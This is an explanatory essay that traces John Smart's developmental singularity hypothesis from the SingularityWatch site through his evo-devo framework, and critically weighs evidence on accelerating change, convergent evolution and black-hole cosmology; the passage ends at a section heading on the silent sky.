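# John Smart's Developmental Singularity and the SingularityWatch Writings

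## What SingularityWatch was and what Smart meant by a developmental singularity

John M. Smart is an American futurist who has written since 1999 about accelerating change, the claim that major changes in nature, society or technology follow one another at ever shorter intervals. His central proposal is the developmental singularity hypothesis. Smart holds that technological civilizations predictably reach a stage of machine intelligence beyond the human level, much as an embryo becomes an adult. He thinks the same process carries intelligence into ever denser and more efficient physical forms, which eventually resemble black holes. He first set out his views on the website SingularityWatch and later worked through a foundation, a conference series and a research community.

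The proposal builds on two older ideas. The first is accelerating change. Its most familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Smart and other writers extend the pattern far into the past. Billions of years separate the first cells from the first animals, while farming, industry and computing all fall within the last twelve thousand years or so. The second idea is the technological singularity, the arrival of machine intelligence beyond the human level and the very rapid change that would follow. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates it in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine than people could, and that machine could build a better one still. The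 science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the event in the early 1980s. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans".

Either idea could be true without the other. Change might speed up for centuries and then level off before anyone built a thinking machine, or a single breakthrough might produce one even if nothing else had been speeding up. Smart treats the machine as the outcome of the long acceleration, and most of what is distinctive in his work follows from this view.

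### From SingularityWatch to the Evo-Devo Institute

Smart had worked in private education for ten years before he took up the subject. He had a business degree from Berkeley and six years of postgraduate coursework across the biological, medical, cognitive, computer and physical sciences, according to Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* (2005), a set of biographies for a project on contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. By the time of a later profile, Singularity Weblog's *John Smart*, he also had a master's degree in futures studies from the University of Houston. Another profile, Edge's *John Smart*, dates the start of SingularityWatch.com to 1999.

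An early version of the site survives because a reader copied it. In *Re*, a September 2000 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human biological limits through technology, J. R. Molloy (2000) pasted the text of the home page. The page was plainly the work of one enthusiast. Smart introduced himself as the teacher who ran the site, offered three mailing lists with different volumes of mail, set a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as homework and told readers that understanding the singularity would help their investments. He also promised a book of his own for that summer, but was still writing one at the end of 2005.

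Smart explained there that a "Singularity Watcher" was not necessarily convinced that the singularity would happen, or happy about it, but did not want to be caught off guard. Further down the page, he wrote of constraints that appeared to make it "an inevitable near-future event". He showed no sign of seeing a conflict between these positions, and both recur in his later work. Others on the list saw the site as a place for publicity and study. Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re*, said its work was spreading the idea, research and, eventually, conferences. He was comparing it with the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had just told the list that the institute existed to build a superintelligence.

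Smart renamed the site Acceleration Watch, most probably between March 2004 and December 2005. Planeta Reboque's blog post *Singularity Watch* (2004) quoted the site under its old name on 19 March 2004, and the Invitation to ETI biography pointed to accelerationwatch.com by 30 December 2005. The March 2004 bound is less certain because the blogger may have kept using the old name after Smart dropped it.

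Sources also disagree about when the nonprofit behind the site was founded. *Understanding the Singularity*, Peter Y. Chou's (2003) account of a talk he heard Smart give at Stanford University, dates the Institute for Accelerating Change to 2002. The organization, now called the Acceleration Studies Foundation, gives 2003 in its own history. It may have started informally in 2002 and been legally founded in 2003, though neither source includes that explanation. It was active by May 2003, when Smart spoke as its chairman. It was then called the Institute for the Study of Accelerating Change until its newsletter, *Accelerating Times* (2005), announced the present name to about 3,100 readers on 1 February 2005.

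Between 2003 and 2005 Smart and his colleagues ran three Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford. The first covered acceleration as a universal process, the second covered the convergence of physical and virtual space, and the third covered artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, the use of machines to extend human thinking. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of intelligence amplification, spoke at the third. After other groups began holding singularity conferences, the foundation returned to research. In 2008 it started Evo Devo Universe, a community of scholars named after "evo-devo", biologists' shorthand for the joint study of evolution and embryonic development. The community became the Evo-Devo Institute in 2024, and the foundation now describes itself as the institute's research subsidiary.

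### Twins and their thumbprints

Smart takes the words "evolution" and "development" from biology and uses each in a narrower sense. Evolution in his sense is the branching, experimental and unpredictable part of change in a complex system. Development is the converging part, which follows a life cycle and has a predictable broad outcome. Chou's notes list the stages of the cycle as growth, maturity, replication and senescence. Both kinds of change occur in the same system at the same time, so a single history has both evolutionary and developmental features.

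His key example in the Stanford talk was "The Twin's Thumbprints". Chou wrote down the name without the explanation, but the biology makes the point clear enough. Identical twins grow from one fertilized egg and carry practically the same genes. Both grow two arms and two eyes, develop similar faces, and reach puberty at about the same age. Someone who had watched one twin grow up could forecast all this for the other. They could not predict the other's thumbprint, because the fine ridges of the skin depend on small accidents of growth and pressure in the womb. In Smart's terms, the shared traits are development and the thumbprints are evolution. Biologists use "evolution" to mean change in populations over generations, but Smart stretches it to cover whatever is contingent, at any scale.

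Smart then extends the comparison with twins to planets. Two Earth-like worlds would pass through the same broad stages and arrive at machine intelligence, but their species, nations and inventions would differ, as twins' thumbprints do. Evo Devo Universe presents a version of this idea for its members to investigate, that the major transitions in the history of life might be highly probable on every Earth-like planet.

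In Chou's record of the talk, Smart says that most of the future is not predictable, but "special subsets are extremely predictable". One such subset is the direction of change. Information processing keeps moving to new substrates, the physical media that carry it, such as genes, neurons and transistors, and each new substrate needs less space, time, energy and matter for a given computation. Smart calls this STEM compression (MEST compression in his early writings). He also considers the order of the broad stages and the arrival of machine intelligence predictable.

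Smart's dates are much looser. The home page of 2000 put the singularity 10 to 140 years away, depending on whom one asked. By 2003 he had a timetable of shortening ages that ended around 2060, but the text that Chou reproduces calls one stretch of it a "caricature", which is roughly what the thumbprint example suggests. He leaves open which technologies get there first and, above all, how well people fare on the way. The Stanford talk closed with questions including which paths of technology development are better or worse, and what options people have for controlling machines that grow more autonomous. He also proposed that the future growth curve of the poorer countries is "largely ours to choose". The Acceleration Studies Foundation likewise holds that humanity does not fully control acceleration, but has a responsibility to guide it towards humane ends. The announcement for the second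 conference, Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), summarised this idea as "the singularity will be us".

Evo Devo Universe lists three ways to recognise development: observe a system over its whole life cycle, compare similar ecosystems on different continents, or simulate the causes on a computer, as the biologist Eric Davidson did for the genes that build a sea urchin. The first two require more than one case. People can predict how a twin will grow because billions of other people have already grown up, but they have only one technological civilization to observe. Smart was aware of this difficulty. In another of his closing questions at Stanford, he asked the audience how they would tell evolutionary randomness from a developmental trajectory.

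### Six meanings of "singularity"

Reconstructing what Smart meant depends mostly on two early texts of different kinds. The first is Smart's own essay, *What is the Singularity?* (Smart, 2001), which appeared in February 2001 on SingularityWatch and on Kurzweil's website. Half of it is a history of the idea from Alan Turing and John von Neumann onwards. The essay already contains the claim about substrates, but in it Smart uses "evolution" for everything, including the steady trend towards efficiency that he later classed as development.

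The other text is Chou's notes on the 37 slides Smart showed to about thirty people in the lounge of a Stanford dormitory on 20 May 2003. Chou mixed the notes with bracketed comments and passages copied from Smart's site, and many of the later slides survive only as titles. The notes are therefore good evidence for Smart's categories but poor evidence for his reasons. They list six kinds of singularity.

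| Kind of singularity | Meaning, after Chou's notes |
|---|---|
| Mathematical | A point where an equation gives an infinite value |
| Physical | An abrupt jump, such as water turning to ice |
| Cosmological | A black hole, its theoretical reverse (a white hole) or a big bang |
| Computational | The cosmos regarded as one large computer |
| Developmental | Accelerating change that converges on a common outcome |
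| Technological | Machines that are in effect conscious |

Futurists who say "the singularity" usually mean the technological kind. Smart thought this idea combined at least seven separate claims, and he assigned each to a source. He called the emergence of AI that can compete with humans the AI singularity. He traced the claim of a sudden break to the physical sense of "singularity", and the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards to the computational sense, though he had reservations about the second claim. He attributed the remaining four to the developmental singularity: the process is convergent, hierarchical, near-instantaneous and reproductive.

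Chou records only a word for each, so their meaning has to come from the rest of the talk and the 2001 essay. Convergence means reaching the same result by different routes, as the twins' bodies do. Hierarchy means that each stage builds on the ones before it and works in a new medium. Smart's essay describes five such epochs, in which first atoms and molecules, then genes, neurons, ideas and finally technology carry the information. Near-instantaneous change is technological change that becomes "effectively instantaneous from the perspective of current biological humanity". This depends on the observer as well as the process, since change only has to become too fast for human beings to follow step by step, not infinitely fast.

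Reproduction is the strangest of the four. Smart asked his audience whether intelligent life might be on its way to creating a local black hole that would "bounce" into a new universe, as a seed produces an organism that produces new seeds. This idea is hard to separate from his argument, because he defines development as running through a life cycle, which includes replication. Embryos are predictable because they come from a long line of ancestors that went through the same stages. If universes do not reproduce, they have no such ancestors, so calling cosmic history "development" is only an analogy with embryos, and Smart's prediction loses the mechanism that makes embryos predictable.

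The technological and developmental singularities are separate claims, so a reader can accept the first and reject the second. Accelerating Times listed them as two hypotheses. In the Stanford talk, the first is an event around 2060, and the second is where the process leads afterward. Smart has expressed much less confidence in the second than his home page of 2000 expressed in the singularity at large. His 2004 summary of the developmental singularity hypothesis, listed in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books*, is titled "What I Believe But Cannot Prove". The same list describes a later chapter for a NASA volume that presents three increasingly specific hypotheses, ending with the developmental singularity. Smart asks there whether they are valid models or "unsupportable speculation", and answers that time will tell.

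### Where others placed him

Academic writers on the singularity have mostly grouped Smart with the accelerating change school. Chalmers mentions him in a footnote, right after a passage that divides the field into three schools: accelerating change, represented by Kurzweil; an "event horizon" school around Vinge, which stresses that the future becomes unforeseeable; and Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers credits Smart with a detailed history of these ideas that focuses on accelerating change, but does not discuss his developmental singularity hypothesis.

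Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorts the meanings of the term into nine types. He puts Smart beside Kurzweil in the first, which he defines as exponential or faster growth in technology, accompanied by economic and social change. This fits Smart, who believes in such growth and cites computing as the main evidence, but it leaves out his interest in convergence. Sandberg touches on that interest when he discusses how systems join into larger wholes, as single cells once joined into animals. He says a key issue is whether such transitions converge, so that similar circumstances produce similar forms of organisation, and a footnote names this as one of the concerns of Smart's theory.

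That footnote comes closer to the developmental claim than the classification does. A growth curve shows how fast one history has moved, but not whether a second history would have gone the same way, and a planet could accelerate by luck. Convergence also doesn't require acceleration. Embryos are the model case of development, yet Evo Devo Universe itself notes that the production of new complexity slows down in the early embryo, and humans stop growing taller in adulthood. Smart therefore needs evidence that change really has been speeding up, and separate grounds for thinking that it would speed up elsewhere and arrive at the same place.

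## Evidence from history: shortening ages and faster computing

Smart's historical case starts from a calendar that the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which compresses the history of the universe into one year. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, each day stands for about 38 million years and each second for about 440. The Earth forms in early September, the dinosaurs appear around Christmas, and everything since Copernicus takes little more than the last second. Chou gave 15 September for the dinosaurs, presumably by mistake, but he also recorded the J-shaped curve that interested Smart, which stays almost flat and then rises steeply. Smart's own version was U-shaped, probably because particles and the first atomic nuclei also formed within minutes of the big bang. If so, cosmic change slowed for billions of years before it sped up, and acceleration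 does not hold for the whole of history.

Because a calendar contains only dates, Smart added a physical quantity, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. He showed the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measurements of it at Stanford, citing Chaisson's *Cosmic Evolution* (2001).

| System | Energy flow (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 |
| Stars | 2 |
| Early planets | 75 |
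| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
| Human brains | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Internal combustion engines | about 10⁶ |
| Jet engines | about 10⁸ |
| Pentium chips | about 10¹¹ |

The values for stars and brains are easy to confirm. Dividing the Sun's output by its mass gives about 2, and a 20-watt brain weighing 1.35 kilograms gives about 150,000. The chip's value is more doubtful because it depends on what one weighs. A Pentium of that period drew perhaps 60 watts and contained a third of a gram of silicon, which gives about 2 billion. The value could reach 100 billion only if one weighed just the thin layer that holds the transistors. A whole desktop computer, at 100 watts and 10 kilograms, comes out slightly below a brain. A jet engine ranks hundreds of times above a brain, so energy flow can hardly be a measure of intelligence.

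### Moving to a new medium

Most growth runs into limits. Bacteria in a dish double until the food runs out, and a graph of their numbers forms an S-curve. Smart accepted that populations, ideas and individual technologies follow this pattern, which he attributed in the Stanford talk to scarce resources and competition from rivals of similar complexity. But in his 2001 essay he called arguments from such limits "astonishingly irrelevant" to information processing as a whole. He argued that each medium saturates, but information processing has always moved on to a more efficient one, which escapes the old resource limit and at first has no rivals of its own kind. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can then add up to a curve that keeps rising.

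His most recent example is computing hardware, which went from mechanical parts to electromechanical ones, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits in about a century. Smart expected integrated circuits to reach their limit of miniaturization around 2010, and this date makes the example a good test. Clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept adding transistors, divided the work among many processors and stayed with silicon. The integrated circuit entered computers in the 1960s and still does practically all the world's computing, so it has lasted longer than vacuum tubes and separate transistors combined. Smart was right that computing power would keep growing, but it grew without the change of medium that his argument relies on, and the intervals between media have become longer.

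Progress within the old medium also became harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. He is arguing against Good's intelligence explosion through self-improving AI and does not discuss Smart's theory, but his point about research productivity also applies to it. Smart's argument concerns the resources that a computation uses once the hardware exists, and these can keep falling while the labour and capital needed to invent the next medium increase.

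Past changes of medium also do not guarantee another. Five generations of hardware contain only four changes, too few to support a law, and the number of changes in the longer history depends on who counts them. Smart listed five epochs in 2001 and eight substrates in 2003, including galaxies, stars and an "AI-hyperconscious" medium that did not yet exist.

### The arithmetic of the developmental spiral

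Smart set out the acceleration in a timetable called the developmental spiral. It starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago and continues through tribes, farming and empires to five recent ages, most of which he divided into subcycles.

| Age | Dates | Length of each subcycle (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 1390–1770 | 110, 100, 90, 80 |
| Industrial | 1770–1950 | 70, 60, 50 |
| Information | 1950–2020 | 40, 30 |
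| Symbiotic | 2020–2050 | 20, 10 |
| Autonomy | 2050–2060 | 10 |

Chou's notes date the Scientific Age from 1500 in one place but give its length as 380 years, which only fits a start in 1390. Counting from 1390, each subcycle is ten years shorter than the one before. Their lengths, from 110 years down to 10, add up to 660 years, so the last one ends in 2050. The next subcycle should then last zero years, but Smart instead added another decade, in which he imagined cycles of five, two and one years, to reach 2060.

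Periods that shrink by a fixed amount have to run out, whatever they contain. If the first lasts L years and each later one is d years shorter than the one before, the series ends after about L/d periods, and when d divides L exactly it lasts L(L + d)/2d years in total. The end date is very sensitive to d. With the same start in 1390 and the same first period of 110 years, steps of twelve years would end the series in 1950, and steps of eight years would end it in 2202. Nobody can date a scientific revolution precisely enough to choose between these step sizes. Smart's own examples fit the periods loosely. He illustrates the subcycle that starts in 1390 with the scholar Nicole Oresme, who died in 1382. When Smart showed the table in 2003, four of its twelve subcycles had not yet ended.

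If each period instead lasts a constant fraction r of the one before, the total is L/(1 − r), where L is the length of the first period, so infinitely many periods fit into a finite time. To get from 1390 to 2060 with a first period of 110 years, r has to be about 0.84. The end date is still sensitive to r, since 0.80 gives 1940 and 0.90 gives 2490. The rule can be tested before the end date, though, because every pair of neighbouring periods should have the same ratio. In Smart's subcycles, the ratio falls from 0.91 at the start to 0.5 between the last two shrinking periods. His five larger ages come closer to a constant ratio, as each is between a third and a half as long as the one before. But only the Scientific and Industrial Ages had ended by 2003, so only one of those four ratios came from completed ages.

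Each kind of series implies a different kind of growth. A quantity that doubles in every period grows exponentially if the periods are equally long, and it never reaches infinity. If the periods shrink by a constant ratio, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a definite date. Thorstad warns about such curves with an example from demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and got an infinite number of people in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

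Population can at least be measured in a single unit. Smart also showed his audience a formula that the chemist Richard Dickerson published after counting 23 solved protein structures up to 1977. It predicted 12,066 structures by March 2001, and the actual number was 12,123. The forecast is impressive, but it concerns one kind of thing that anyone can count. The spiral puts spoken language, organised warfare, steam engines and computers on one curve, and there is no common unit for deciding which of them deserves an age. People also know recent centuries in far more detail than remote ones, so a list of milestones will tend to crowd towards the present even if change has been steady.

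Economic output gives a common unit, but IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity* objects that the familiar productivity chart, nearly flat until about 1750 and then almost vertical, follows the spread of capitalism. It argues that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress. Smart starts his Industrial Age in 1770, close to the bend in that chart.

### Has innovation slowed down?

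The physicist Jonathan Huebner counted inventions and reached the opposite conclusion in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided the number per year by world population, and fitted a modified bell curve. The rate peaked in 1873 and fell through most of the twentieth century. He treated the area under the curve as everything that would ever be economically worth inventing, and estimated that humanity had reached 85 percent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038. His second measure, patents issued to US residents per head of the US population, peaked in 1916 but rose again in the 1990s.

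Huebner's long decline in innovation depends largely on dividing by population. Smart's claim is about how quickly society changes, and a large society can change faster even if each member invents less. Huebner noted that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. Multiplying his fitted curve by population gives about 22 important developments a year in 1873, about 41 around 1980 and about 34 in 2004. This removes the long decline, but the recent downturn doesn't support Smart's claim.

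Newer data weaken the case for Huebner's downturn. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia. They found that world innovations per head had increased tremendously over the very long run, with a steady rise in the United States over the last century and stagnation in many European countries. They ended their data at 1999 because Wikipedia might not yet cover later inventions properly. Huebner's list ran to 2003 and came from a book published in 2004, so a similar lag in coverage could have lowered his last data points.

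Smart answered Huebner in a review the same year. Using more recent data, he found that US patents per head had returned to 95 percent of their early peak. Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) also reported this figure. The comparison with Huebner may not be exact. Smart said he had used different tables from the patent office, and Huebner had counted only patents held by US residents, according to a passage quoted in stbalbach's forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005).

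In his other, more ambitious reply, Smart accepted that innovation by people might be slowing, perhaps because richer people need fewer new things, but he thought machines were taking over the work. In Adler's New Scientist article *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Smart gave the example of a modern car, whose design and production involve a great deal of computation that nobody lists as an invention. Huebner responded that any progress historians of technology miss is probably minor.

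This is too quick, since thousands of small improvements can matter more than one famous machine. But Smart's reply also weakens his own evidence. If the important changes no longer appear in lists of inventions, such lists cannot show that change is accelerating either, and the spiral is a list of this kind. Measures of what machines can do, such as the cost of a computation, would be better evidence for his view. Smart could also draw on Huebner's paper, which allows that the limit may lie in the human brain and names artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again.

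The physicist Theodore Modis took a position between them, telling Adler that exponential growth could not last but that he did not expect innovation to collapse. He thought the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. This is the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth is fastest and forecasters are most likely to mistake it for explosive growth that will continue. Andrey Korotayev, whose group dates the singularity to 2106, likewise told IQ.HSE, a Russian university magazine, that global acceleration was already over. Smart gave Adler a window of 2040 to 2080.

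### The 2003 forecasts in 2026

Some of Smart's forecasts can already be compared with events. He expected people to talk to computers in ordinary language between 2020 and 2040. This happened early in that period, and it was not an obvious forecast in 2003. For the same years he expected "personality capture", in which a system builds a model of its user from conversation and recordings. Chatbots remember facts about their users and can imitate a style of writing, but this is at most a beginning of personality capture.

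Machine autonomy has advanced faster than Smart predicted. He placed "significant though still limited autonomy" in the 2040s and strong autonomy around 2050. According to *When AI builds itself* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents can already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Anthropic adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. This fits Smart's description of the 2040s fairly well, at least for software, and has come about fifteen years early.

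Smart also expected a different route. He thought evolutionary computing and hardware that redesigns itself would become important in these decades, but today's language models come from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. He could reply that, in his terms, the route belongs to evolution and only the destination to development. That reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because he can count any forecast that succeeds as development and any that fails as evolution. For a fair test, he would have to say beforehand which forecasts belong to which category. He did put dates on these forecasts, and the date for autonomy looks too late.

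There is better evidence for the present acceleration than for the spiral. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. This supports Smart's view of the last few years, but it does not establish that the growth will last, the assumption Thorstad attacks.

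### When the gains come from algorithms

Smart's historical argument relies heavily on hardware, but much of the recent progress in AI has come from other sources. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an outside source, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes six machines to train this year would take one such machine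 next year.

Whether this counts for or against Smart depends on which version of his claim is used. A better algorithm performs the same function with fewer computations, though each computation takes the same resources as before, so it counts as STEM compression if compression is measured by function. Smart also counts virtualization, the replacement of physical processes by information and simulation, as a driver of accelerating change, and his reply to Huebner already addressed progress hidden in software. Kaplan's statement therefore fits Smart's general picture of doing more with less.

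It fits the argument about substrates less well, because growth has continued and even accelerated, mostly through better use of the same medium. The history of hardware is then a poor guide to when machine intelligence will arrive, and it gives no reason to expect algorithms to keep improving. A task may need a minimum number of steps, whatever the method.

Hardware still partly determines how fast AI improves. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses algorithms that help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. He thinks the effect is probably too small to significantly slow AI that improves its own software. But where it holds, developers need more computing power to get the full benefit of a better algorithm. They can get that power from denser chips, as Smart's account would predict, or from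 larger data centres, which use more space, energy and matter.

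## Evidence from biology and cosmology: convergence, black holes and the absence of alien signals

The record of acceleration on Earth describes only one planet. Smart's reasons for expecting other planets to take the same course come from biology and cosmology. He set them out most fully in *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter he wrote in 2008 for a NASA volume published in 2009. It contains three nested models. The outermost treats the universe as a system that processes information. Inside it is the "evo devo universe", which both evolves and develops in Smart's senses of the words. The innermost is the developmental singularity, which leads intelligence to black holes and new universes. Smart warns that each model is more speculative than the one around it.

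His argument starts with organisms, which combine random variation with a predictable sequence of growth, reproduction and death. Evolution on Earth has produced some of the same forms several times, so some outcomes may be nearly inevitable. If universes also reproduce, and some leave more offspring than others, a universe could inherit a programme of development much as an embryo does. Intelligence would then be a normal stage of its life cycle.

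### What evolution repeats

For biological evidence, Smart relies on the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who collected cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, such as eyes, jointed limbs and tool use. Smart's clearest example is the streamlined fin. Water resists a moving body in the same way on every planet, so any animal that has to swim fast benefits from much the same shape. The shape arises by chance and persists because it reduces drag. Smart expects two Earth-like planets to share many such features, including the 35 or so basic animal body plans of the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

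The fin is a good example of convergence because its cause would operate elsewhere. The 35 body plans each arose only once, so they are not examples of convergence, and nobody has shown that physics requires these plans rather than others. Intelligence that builds machines has also arisen only once. Crows and chimpanzees make tools, but neither has anything like a technology that improves from one generation to the next. Lineages on Earth are also not fully independent trials. Octopuses and humans evolved their camera-like eyes separately, but both grow them with the help of a gene inherited from a common ancestor.

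Smart names Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* as a possible test. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations from one ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster and have larger cells, which is the kind of convergence Smart predicts. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability re-evolved mostly in the later samples, so it depended on mutations the population had happened to acquire earlier. Technology could converge, as cell size did, or depend on chance events, as citrate use did.

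Selection is also a problem, because people can only ask how common intelligence is from a planet where it arose. They would find it there even if it arose on only one planet in a trillion. Smart answers that if the universe develops, observers appear where development puts them, so one should not treat them as a random sample. This assumes that the universe develops, which is the claim convergence was supposed to support. Smart ends one discussion of selection with "Let us grant that bias exists and move on," which suggests he found the subject unrewarding.

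### Universes with ancestors

Smart uses cosmological natural selection, which the physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992, to argue that the universe has the kind of ancestry that makes embryos predictable. Physics contains many numbers that no theory explains, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces. Smart counts 19 in the standard model of particle physics and about 15 more elsewhere. Many of them seem to lie in the narrow range that allows stars, chemistry and life.

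Smolin suggested that matter collapsing into a black hole "bounces" and begins a new universe, whose physical constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes that form more black holes leave more offspring, so after many generations most universes have constants that favor black hole formation. Massive stars produce both black holes and the elements that living things need, so a universe that forms many black holes also tends to produce those elements. The idea is testable because it implies that changing any of the constants should usually reduce the number of black holes. Smart reports that by the mid-1990s Smolin's team had tested this for 8 of about 20 constants in simple simulations, and that the results agreed with the theory.

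Life is only a by-product of the process Smolin describes. Smart thinks this is an oversight, since intelligence affects reproduction in the more complex animals. The cosmologist Edward Harrison and the complexity theorist James Gardner had already proposed that intelligent beings create new universes. Smart's version gives these beings much less power. No organism redesigns its own embryology in one generation, and large changes to development are usually fatal, so he expects intelligences to make only small improvements to the "seed" of the next universe. In this view, their predecessors in earlier universes were "Not gods, but ancestors". Smart also expects intelligence to end up in black holes, which connects Smolin's mechanism of reproduction to Smart's own forecast for technology.

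He extends the comparison to the physical constants. He likens those that would ruin the universe's complexity if they changed slightly to the genes that control an embryo, which hardly vary between species. He likens the less sensitive constants to the genes behind individual differences. But a sensitive constant would be just as sensitive in a universe that had no parent. Embryologists can alter a gene, watch the embryo change and find the alteration in its offspring, but cosmologists have no equivalent experiment. No one knows how a black hole could transmit the laws of physics with small changes, either. The physicist Stephon Alexander says in Smithsonian magazine's *Earth's Organisms Developed Via Evolution. Some Theorists Wonder* that only a theory of quantum gravity could explain it, and physicists do not have one.

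Smart's changes also make Smolin's idea harder to test. Reasoning by analogy with organisms, which divide their resources between reproduction and their own bodies, he denies that universes produce as many black holes as possible. A simulation showing that some small change would yield more black holes would therefore be evidence against Smolin's version but not Smart's. Smart also doesn't estimate how many black holes intelligent life would add. The Milky Way probably has about 100 million black holes left by dead stars, so even a million civilizations making one each would add only one percent. Selection can work on an advantage of that size over many generations, but someone would have to show that the advantage exists.

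Some recent astronomical observations fit Smolin's idea. In July 2022, four days before the James Webb Space Telescope released its first data, the writer Julian Gough published a prediction based on the idea: giant black holes formed very early, straight from collapsing gas, and galaxies grew around them. According to Smithsonian magazine, the telescope then found galaxies forming earlier than standard models expected. One of them, seen as it was 470 million years after the big bang, had a black hole nearly as massive as all its stars combined. But other cosmologists had already proposed direct collapse without ancestral universes, and Alexander thinks standard cosmology may also explain the observations. Early black holes are not evidence for or against the role of intelligence, which is Smart's addition to Smolin's idea.

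Smart makes only modest claims for this part of the theory. He calls the evo devo universe a "just so" story and a "suspicious fantasy" to treat with caution until someone can evaluate it more objectively. The developmental singularity is more specific, so he hopes observers can confirm or refute it fairly soon.

### Compression down to a black hole

In the NASA chapter, STEM compression covers density, meaning how much activity fits in a given space, as well as efficiency. Smart traces the most complex things in the universe through ever smaller regions, from matter spread everywhere to galaxies, stars, the surfaces of planets, cities and soon computers. The forces that hold the working parts together also become weaker, from nuclear forces to chemical bonds, the connections between brain cells and the control of electrons in a transistor. Gravity is the weakest binding force left.

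Part of this trend follows from how he draws up the list. Cities are on planets and planets are in galaxies, so the entries would get smaller even if complexity had no tendency to shrink. The list also gives no reason to expect the next step to be smaller than an atom. The step to gravity is also odd because gravity is weak between two particles but overwhelming in a black hole.

Smart's positive reasons for the black hole are better. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a black hole would be the limiting case of a computer. An ordinary computer loses time while data travel between memory and processor. A black hole would remove this delay, because a signal would cross the whole system in about the time it takes to change one bit. But the maximum number of operations per second depends on the energy available, so a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ whether it filled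 a litre or had collapsed into a black hole. Compression would therefore help with problems in which each step needs the result of the last, but would do little for work that many processors can share.

His next reason is that time passes more slowly near a black hole. A clock hovering at distance r from the centre of a non-rotating black hole runs slower than a distant clock by the factor √(1 − R/r), where R is the radius of the hole's edge, or horizon. If r is one percent larger than R, the outside universe appears to run about ten times faster, and if r is one millionth larger, about a thousand times faster. A civilization close enough to the horizon could watch the rest of cosmic history in what felt like a short time. Smart thinks it would want to, because outer space would have become repetitive. He cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit that people may have found nearly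 every kind of astronomical phenomenon by about 2200.

This works for a civilization that hovers near the black hole, which would take enormous and continuous thrust. Smart also claims that outside clocks run arbitrarily fast as seen from inside. That is wrong for a simple black hole, because anyone who falls in sees only a limited part of the outside future before reaching the centre. Hovering also slows the civilization's own computers by the same factor, so each computation takes longer by an outside clock, which is the reverse of time compression. A catalogue of kinds is also a poor measure of what remains to learn. Smart himself expects every civilization to have a unique history and unique knowledge, so other civilizations would be worth visiting.

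Smart proposes that the intelligences inside black holes would meet later, as galaxies and their black holes merge over the next 50 to 100 billion years. They would compete, cooperate and pool their knowledge before producing new universes. He suggests that the Milky Way and its neighbours would supply between two and two million participants, probably nearer the high end. Nobody knows how an intelligence could survive inside a black hole. Smart suggests building it from structures much smaller than atoms, and he concedes that it would be in "a jail of its own choosing", since no information could get out. If Stephen Hawking was right that black holes radiate, a small one would also be short-lived, and one of a thousand tonnes would evaporate in less than two minutes.

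Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković conclude in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization seeking to compute as much as possible should sleep until the universe is much colder. Erasing a bit takes less energy at low temperatures, so waiting could multiply the total achievable computation by 10³⁰. Whether a civilization should wait or compress itself towards a black hole depends on whether it values speed or energy more. Smart's theory assumes that every civilization values speed more.

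### An explanation for the silent sky

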